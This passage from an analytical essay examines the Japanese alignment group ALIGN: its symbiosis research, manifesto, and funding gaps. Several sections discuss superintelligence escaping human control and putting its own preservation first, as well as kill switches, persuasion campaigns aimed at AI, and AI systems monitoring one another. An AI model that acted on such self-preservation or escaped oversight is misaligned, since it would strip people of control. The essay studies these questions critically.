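That search led to collective predictive coding, a theory from Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University about how groups come to share symbols. In its basic model, one agent proposes a name for an object, and another accepts or rejects it depending on how well it fits what the second agent has perceived. Over many rounds, the accepted names approximate the conclusion that a single observer would reach with both agents' perceptions. In *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024), Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues, including Hayashi, applied the model to research, where a scientist's paper is the proposal and peer review decides whether to accept it. ALIGN aimed to apply the theory to the stability question on Takahashi's map. In *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human–AI Synergy* (2025), Hayashi and Sakamoto worked out how shared symbols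 act like an external force on each agent's beliefs. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), which lists ALIGN among its authors' affiliations, argues that a society can be coherent while several worldviews persist as separate peaks in a stable distribution of beliefs. It leaves the design of suitable AI agents as a research agenda, so the original question about superintelligence still seems open.

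At an ALIGN-linked discussion in July 2025, Hayashi suggested that if people could not physically shut down a group of AI agents, they might change the agents' beliefs through language, much as an election campaign does. Hayashi called this "cognitive warfare against AI" and pointed out that language can also implant false beliefs. The proposal is in some tension with the goal stated in Hayashi's CCBT profile, a society where people and AI "stand on equal footing". An AI that is better at persuasion than people would have the advantage in such a campaign.

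### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

Yamakawa's work starts from the possibility that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. His *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024) sets out a research programme, called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, on how humanity could adapt and survive in a world dominated by a superintelligence.

The programme has three premises. The first, which Yamakawa calls "superintelligence arrival realism", is that AI beyond human control will very probably appear, because the technology keeps advancing and its development is hard to stop. The second, "superintelligence-centered long-termism", is that any superintelligence that survives will be motivated to maintain its own software and hardware, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that continues to exist. The third, "conditional preservation of human values", concerns how people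 can adapt, given both predictions, while keeping as many of their present values as possible.

That last premise is a choice about what to aim for, and the predictions before it could be wrong. Yamakawa acknowledged that superintelligence might take more than a century, that humanity might decide to stop, or that somebody might find a way to control it. In any of these cases, the research might go unused. The programme is therefore best understood as insurance, which can be worth having even if control will probably succeed, as long as the research has some chance of helping.

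Yamakawa divided the work into analysing superintelligence, guiding it and strengthening humanity. Analysing it would include estimating what humans are worth to a superintelligence and at what stage it would no longer need them. Guiding it could involve an AI modelled on the human brain that acts as an interpreter between humans and the superintelligence. Yamakawa also considered weapons, such as switches for attacking AI with electromagnetic pulses, and bluffing about how many kill switches people have, but warned that such measures could destroy trust. The ideas for strengthening humanity range from redefining the purpose of life without work to settling in space.

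The first proposal was about the survival and welfare of humankind, but Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) added the well-being of AI in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*. In a comment under Yamakawa's proposal, Yoshinori Okamoto called AI rights an important element and announced a first workshop for 3 March 2025 at a major American AI conference.

### The manifesto and the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter

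On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa presented a one-sentence manifesto at Interop Tokyo, a technology event, and asked people to sign it. Signatories declare that the best hope for humanity's future is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to live in symbiosis, look after each other's well-being and prevent catastrophes. Yamakawa's announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), lists nine early signatories, including the information theorist Shunichi Amari, Taniguchi, the American AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, a manga artist and a science fiction writer. Yamakawa published the manifesto as an individual, not on behalf of ALIGN.

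The announcement contrasts "equal coexistence" with Western attempts at unilateral control. Yamakawa's plans were more complicated than that. At a discussion on 15 July 2025, which AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025) describes, Yamakawa proposed four pillars:

- research on how AI systems could form ethical principles by themselves that favour humanity
- an "AI immune system", in which AI systems monitor and restrain others that go wrong
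- a treaty for the joint defence of humans and AI
- decentralised human organisations that AI systems trust

The last pillar was to help the world move from human-led to shared and then to AI-led governance. Humans would give up more under AI-led governance than under equality, so anyone considering signing would have reason to ask which of the two Yamakawa expected.

The immune system also involves a good deal of control, much of it exercised by machines. At the second discussion a week later, the panel talked about low-level defences that could shut down a misbehaving system within ten seconds. Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the technology company bitgrit, asked how a society of AI systems with different beliefs would decide what counted as misbehaviour. Yamakawa answered that disagreements about facts should shrink as evidence accumulates, but disagreements about values need higher-level rules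 that let different values coexist. Somebody would still have to write those rules or guide AI systems towards them.

On 1 January 2026, ALIGN set up the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter to continue the movement's discussions, signature campaign and research. Yamakawa chairs the chapter's council, which has 13 other members. Several come from fields that alignment groups seldom recruit from, including legal philosophy, phenomenology and the sociology of risk. The chapter invited people to collaborate on AI immune systems and machine ethics, but Yamakawa acknowledged in the founding statement that it had not yet formulated its mission.

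### Coexistence and what the AI wants

A reader of the manifesto's announcement on LessWrong objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment or control problem. Without a solution, the reader argued, the superintelligence would eventually do something people considered catastrophic. Humans can live beside a much more powerful being only as long as it wants them there or has some use for them.

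Another reader defended the manifesto, arguing that it implies more work on alignment and control, and that the coexistence need not be equal. The reader also saw it as a call to prepare for AI that is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned, in which case good preparation might determine how much of human life survives. This interpretation makes the position easier to defend, but only by giving up the equality advertised in the announcement.

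In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) introduced the "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa, Endo and two co-authors (2025) contrasted a "Symbiosis Paradigm" with the "Control Paradigm" and proposed studying the ethical norms that diverse intelligences form autonomously. When an audience member asked what humans could offer AI in return, Yamakawa said AI could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have built up over long periods.

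None of these answers removes the objection. Finding and creating the conditions under which AI becomes benevolent is alignment in the ordinary sense, even if nobody gives the AI orders. An AI could also study biological robustness once and then no longer need people. The paper by Hayashi and Takahashi adds to the difficulty, because a formula that has an agent maximise its own empowerment gives it no reason to protect anyone else's. The symbiosis programme is strongest as a plan for partial failure, in which AI has escaped full control but people can still influence it.

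### Explanations from Japanese culture

The idea of living beside a superintelligence had come up at JAC2023, two years before the manifesto. A senior RIKEN researcher remarked that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible, "but living alongside one seems possible". Conjecture's organisers took this as a sign that Japan was more optimistic about technology than the West. They also thought that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto led people there to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and "aligned by default". A commenter on their review supported this view with examples from popular culture, including the *Astro Boy* comics, in which many stories are about civil rights for robots.

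At the first discussion, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara credited *Astro Boy* for his almost automatic decision to sign the manifesto. Panel members compared a society of many AI systems with Shinto's "eight million gods". According to AI Alignment Network, Matsubara also suggested that Christian ideas of humans as rulers of the world made symbiosis harder to accept in the West.

Organisers and supporters offered these interpretations but have not tested them. A childhood comic may well explain why Matsubara signed, but it cannot show what most Japanese researchers believe. Yamakawa's work also does not fit the organisers' description. He predicts that a superintelligence will probably put its own preservation ahead of humanity, which is nearly the opposite of alignment by default, and he cites Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, central figures in Western writing on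 AI risk. The vocabulary of symbiosis is also used outside Japan. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues in Beijing used it in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), though Yi Zeng had spoken at the Yokohama forum and may have known ALIGN's ideas. Yamakawa was more careful than many of the commentators, and admitted that a Japanese author's background would influence the programme and could bias it.

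### Uptake in Japanese academia

ALIGN's more conventional research appeared at JSAI's 2025 conference, where Takatsuki's session was on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the internal processes that cause a model's behaviour. Aoki and colleagues opened the session with a survey of the field, which they said still lacked a common framework and even a clear definition of "mechanistic". In *Towards Reverse-engineering the Kanizsa Illusion*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) searched an image-processing network for the mechanism behind illusory contours, the edges that people see where none exist. This work concerned single, present-day models, which places it in the top left cell of Takahashi's map.

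Research on societies of AI was more prominent at the 2026 conference. Hayashi co-organised a session that included a paper on social norms and another that used language models to simulate changes of belief. In a separate session, *AI and Society* (2026), Yamakawa presented work under an ALIGN affiliation, and the next speaker discussed communication among superintelligences as a foundation for ethics.

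Hayashi's session also included Fumito Takahashi's *AI Safety Discussions in the Journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 1,302 papers that JSAI's journal published between 2001 and 2025. Only 14 of them (1.08%) contained terms related to AI safety. The count understates recent interest because most of those years came before alignment was a common research topic, and it excludes conference sessions like those ALIGN's members organised.

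## Funding, staffing and results up to 2026

ALIGN's directors did their research alongside jobs elsewhere, and ALIGN stayed small. In June 2024 it had five named leaders, a tentative chief operating officer and about 100 active Slack members, whom Takahashi described as volunteers. In 2026 Koskinen spent about 120 hours examining the finances and grant applications of Japan's AI safety groups. According to the resulting survey, ALIGN had six board members and almost no budget. It held monthly panel talks and tried to raise awareness among researchers. It wanted to expand but lacked the money.

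The board had therefore grown by one at most. The sixth member could be Maruyama or Yoshinori Okamoto, whom Kadoi called a board member in 2024. ALIGN had held a webinar about every three weeks in its first year, so events had probably become less frequent.

ALIGN does not seem to have published accounts, a list of grants or a total for donations. It accepts donations, which donors can earmark for a particular purpose. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which ALIGN set up in January 2026, raises money through these earmarked donations. The chapter names Yamakawa and the company bitgrit as founding supporters but gives no amounts. The best evidence on ALIGN's finances is therefore an estimate by the director of another group.

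| Group | People in 2026 | Money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | About 30 employees | About $56 million |
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none |
| ALIGN | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month, for one employee |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | Enough for half a post |
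| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none |

Excluding J-AISI, the groups in the table total 104 people, though some probably belong to more than one group. Koskinen estimates that these groups have 2.5 full-time paid posts between them. AGI Hub and TARA Tokyo account for up to 1.5 of those, so ALIGN probably had no full-time employee.

In an appeal for funds written before April 2024, AI Safety Tokyo called ALIGN "a new Japan-native funding organization founded in the wake of JAC 2023". But no grants from ALIGN seem to be on record. In 2026, Koskinen wrote that Japan still had no organization that could pass foreign grants on to researchers.

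The appeal and a report on the grant that paid for the 2023 conference also strengthen the link between ALIGN and that conference. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records a grant of $72,827 from the Long-Term Future Fund to Conjecture. Conjecture later told the fund that some Japanese participants were thinking of creating an alignment organisation. The fund doubted the judgement of Conjecture's chief executive and was unsure whether Conjecture would have paid for the event anyway. Its evaluator guessed that these doubts cut the grant's cost-effectiveness to about a quarter. The grant for that weekend was nearly five times AGI Hub's employee costs for a year.

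### Progress on ALIGN's own objective

Over the 18 months to the end of 2025, Takahashi aimed to make alignment and safety a normal part of Japanese policy, research and public discussion. Policy changed the most. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), a law promoting AI took full effect in September 2025, and a cabinet plan that December called for J-AISI's staff to double immediately. But J-AISI defines AI safety in terms of fairness, privacy, security and transparency, without mentioning loss of control of AI. ALIGN's influence is also hard to find. J-AISI's list of organisations whose events it has spoken at includes the AI Governance Association but not ALIGN, despite the talk of collaboration at the September 2024 symposium.

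ALIGN's contribution is clearest in research, where its members organised sessions at JSAI's conferences. Among other groups, J-AISI co-organised a session on the safety of large models at JSAI's 2025 conference, and Shiba AI Lab presented work at ICML and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences.

Accounts differ on how much AI risk is discussed publicly in Japan. Koskinen wrote that AI risks, especially existential ones, were "almost unheard of" among politicians and the public. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a 2026 reply to Koskinen, describes a major newspaper's front page the day after an AI incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The newspaper explained the fairly technical event and cited specialist writing on AI risk. The coverage appeared after ALIGN's deadline, and the incident is a better explanation for it than anything ALIGN did.

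### What became of Kidd's advice

In June 2024, Maruyama asked Kidd what a new organisation like ALIGN should do. Kidd suggested Japanese versions of AI Safety Fundamentals and of ARENA, a course that trains people for technical safety research. He also said Japan would benefit from a physical office where a local group could hold events, sponsor researchers and host visitors. He wanted more applicants to MATS, which then had no scholars from Japan.

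The outcome of ALIGN's introductory course is unknown, and it may not have been the first in Japanese. According to AI Safety Tokyo's appeal, Masayuki Nagai of EA Japan was already hosting an online "Alignment 101/201" study group in Japanese.

TARA Tokyo, not ALIGN, brought ARENA to Tokyo. The engineer who wrote the reply to Koskinen teaches the curriculum to more than 20 students. TARA Tokyo appears to teach in English, since Koskinen lists a shortage of English-speaking student groups among its difficulties. Kidd recommended the ARENA course, but probably not in the language TARA Tokyo uses.

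ALIGN still had no office in 2026. Koskinen mentions work on a physical hub in Tokyo but does not say who is doing it.

There seem to be no figures for Japanese applicants to MATS. Koskinen mentions MATS and ARENA graduates in Japan, but as examples of people the country is losing. These researchers arrive from overseas, work independently for about six months, find no funding and leave the field. Koskinen knows about a dozen of them and, having spoken to roughly a third of the community, guesses that there are two to four times as many. The guess could be too high if researchers from overseas are more likely than others to meet Koskinen, who directs an English-language group.

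Tokyo also lost its main AI safety conference, TAIS, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research hosted in Oxford in 2026. Koskinen sees the move as a sign of the conference's quality, but also of Tokyo's lack of a funded community that could keep it. A shortage of organisers may have contributed. AI Safety Tokyo's founder had returned to Britain in late 2024, and in a 2025 update the group said it was looking for collaborators as well as sponsors for the next conference. It said it lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money, though money could buy some of that time.

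### The case for $2.1 million

Koskinen argues that money is now the main obstacle. The survey's estimate of the funding gap for 2027 is about $2.1 million, the difference between the groups' expected budgets and the budgets at which they would be most effective. Filling the gap could raise full-time posts from 2.5 to 44, with roughly 35 researchers and 10 other staff. Koskinen directs AI Safety Tokyo, one of the groups that would benefit, and says so at the start.

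The plan's $2.1 million does not quite cover its 41.5 new posts at the rate Koskinen gives for a mid-career researcher. That rate is $60,000 a year, made up of a $40,000 salary plus 50% for taxes, insurance and administration, but the budget allows only about $51,000 per post. At $60,000 each, 35 researchers would use the whole amount, leaving nothing for the other staff. Some posts may be cheaper or begin partway through the year. Otherwise the plan would need about $2.5 million, which is still within the range of $1.5 million to $3.2 million in which Koskinen thinks it would work best.

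Koskinen also estimates that a researcher in the United States costs at least 1.8 to 2.3 times as much as one in Japan. The estimate compares average mid-career pay in Japan with entry-level pay at American safety organisations, so the saving could be larger for equally experienced researchers. However, researchers with offers from abroad may not accept the Japanese average.

In 2026 people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications and won only tiny grants for event venues. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. At that rate, seven to nine of the Japanese applications would have succeeded. The comparison is rough, because the fund was already raising its standards by the end of 2022 and the Japanese applicants may have approached other funders. Still, so many failures suggest either that money had become much scarcer or that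 the applications were weak.

Many people do not apply at all. Koskinen gives five reasons, starting with the most common:

- A grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours of work.
- People expect to need ten or more applications, and earlier rejections in the community discourage them.
- Many know only two funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Long-Term Future Fund, and some do not know that foreign funding exists.
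- Some have not worked out their research or plans clearly enough.
- Visa, tax or banking rules prevent some from receiving foreign grants.

Research grants have usually lasted only six to 12 months, which puts off people who could have a secure job at a company. Some groups have had little funding. AI Safety Tokyo's founder paid for its first year personally, then offered to sell a donor the credit for that year's results and received no bids. Open Philanthropy listed the group on its website as the kind of work it might fund, but had never funded it as of the 2025 update.

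Koskinen proposes a new nonprofit that would apply to foreign funders and distribute the money in Japan. Twenty people applying to five funders each would write 100 applications. If they each applied to the nonprofit instead, and it applied to the five funders, there would be 25. The nonprofit would address most of the five obstacles, including the legal one, and could help applicants improve unclear plans, but it would not make foreign funders more willing to pay. Volunteers are already preparing the paperwork. ALIGN has a legal form and rules for handling earmarked donations, which are part of what the nonprofit would need, but Koskinen does not propose using it.

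### Why J-AISI's money does not reach the nonprofits

The $2.1 million is less than 4% of J-AISI's budget, which Koskinen puts at ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, up from ¥380 million the year before. That figure is plausible, since a table from Japan's Cabinet Office includes the strengthening of J-AISI under a ¥24 billion heading for trustworthy AI, along with safety rules for robots and other "physical AI". A supplementary budget is an extra allocation, so J-AISI may not receive $56 million every year.

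The government wants to spend the money on J-AISI itself. In January 2026 the economy ministry, METI, wrote that J-AISI could not do its job properly because its staff and budget were inadequate. J-AISI had about 30 people, compared with roughly 200 at its British counterpart. The Cabinet Office's response to proposals from the ruling party, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, quotes Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's instruction to aim for 200. The party wanted 60 as a first step, with secondments from every ministry and salaries above civil service levels for experts. A second METI plan combines J-AISI's expansion with safety trials in robotics.

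J-AISI has no grant programme to which ALIGN could apply. According to Koskinen, the state's other money for safety research goes through projects commissioned by NEDO, an industrial research agency, and through computing subsidies. Both suit companies and consortia better than small nonprofits. J-AISI must also meet reporting rules that make small payments disproportionately expensive to administer. Its secretariat is part of an IT agency under METI and the Digital Agency, and 12 ministries and agencies help set its direction. J-AISI admits that these layers make it hard to respond quickly, and that limits on public-sector pay make it hard to recruit.

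Koskinen adds that many of J-AISI's leaders also work as executives at large technology companies, which limits their time and could create conflicts of interest. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings, according to J-AISI (2026). This arrangement fits poorly with the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), which calls for a neutral public body to verify AI safety. Koskinen also claims that J-AISI's parent bodies mainly want to attract investment in more capable AI, but this is an outsider's interpretation. The lack of a suitable funding channel would be enough to explain why the nonprofits receive nothing.

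ALIGN probably does not lack contacts. Takahashi's institute, RIKEN, is one of J-AISI's five official partners. Koskinen says community groups run events with J-AISI but have failed to get money from it.

### Money or strategy

In a reply to Koskinen, the engineer accepts that Japan has a funding problem but argues that more money will change little until the country has a "field strategy". The engineer works for a Tokyo company that is building an environment for testing frontier models under contract to J-AISI and the Cabinet Office, and also does research with Shiba AI Lab. The engineer therefore knows both the government and nonprofit sides, but works for a company that earns money from the government's plans.

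The reply starts from the weak position of Asian countries other than China, which have little computing power to bargain with and cannot match American or Chinese salaries or research spending. But their companies are adopting frontier models faster than their governments can regulate them. The engineer concludes that each country should choose a research problem that arises from this adoption, become good at it and publicize its expertise. Ambitious researchers would then have a reason to come even for lower pay.

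Singapore is the main example. It chose AI verification, the independent checking of how deployed systems behave. It published research priorities in 2025 and revised them in July 2026. The Singapore AI safety hub, SASH, built a prototype for verifying what models do when they run, and a group that began within the hub audited DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model. At the end of July, the research organisation FAR.AI opened its first foreign office, in Singapore. The engineer calls this a win for Singapore "causal or not". That qualification is fair, because FAR.AI must have planned the office before the revised priorities came out that month.

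South Korea's government runs a competition for Korean teams to develop foundation models, and the country's safety institute evaluates each model's performance and safety every six months. The engineer sees nothing comparable in Japan and complains that J-AISI's staff do not appear on the panels where their foreign colleagues debate.

That complaint is somewhat unfair. J-AISI belongs to a ten-member international network that runs joint tests of AI models, takes part in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore and helps write international standards. Even Koskinen, who thinks its work has little effect on safety, credits it with making Japan a neutral party in international discussions. Japan is also beginning to specialise in robot safety, building on its strong robotics industry. But this strategy is about making AI products trustworthy, and it offers little to a group like ALIGN that worries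 about superintelligence.

Singapore and South Korea had both a strategy and money, so their examples do not show that strategy matters more. A Korean institute can test national models twice a year only because the state pays for the models and the testing. J-AISI is better evidence for the engineer's view. It had far more money than all the other groups in the table combined, yet according to Koskinen it had published no evaluations of frontier models.

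The argument is weaker for the nonprofits, which have never had enough money to show what they would do with it. The engineer still reasonably asks what Japan can do for AI safety that other countries cannot. Koskinen's answers are low costs, a culture that values caution, and a city where foreign researchers want to live. These are reasons to do research in Japan, but they do not determine what the 35 researchers would study. Koskinen prefers a variety of projects to one large bet on research, and would cut the two research grants first if money ran short.

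Writing and promoting a strategy also takes time. The engineer is drafting one. Koskinen knows people who would, if paid, try to persuade J-AISI and the Cabinet Office to support the nonprofits, but nobody who wants to do it as a volunteer.
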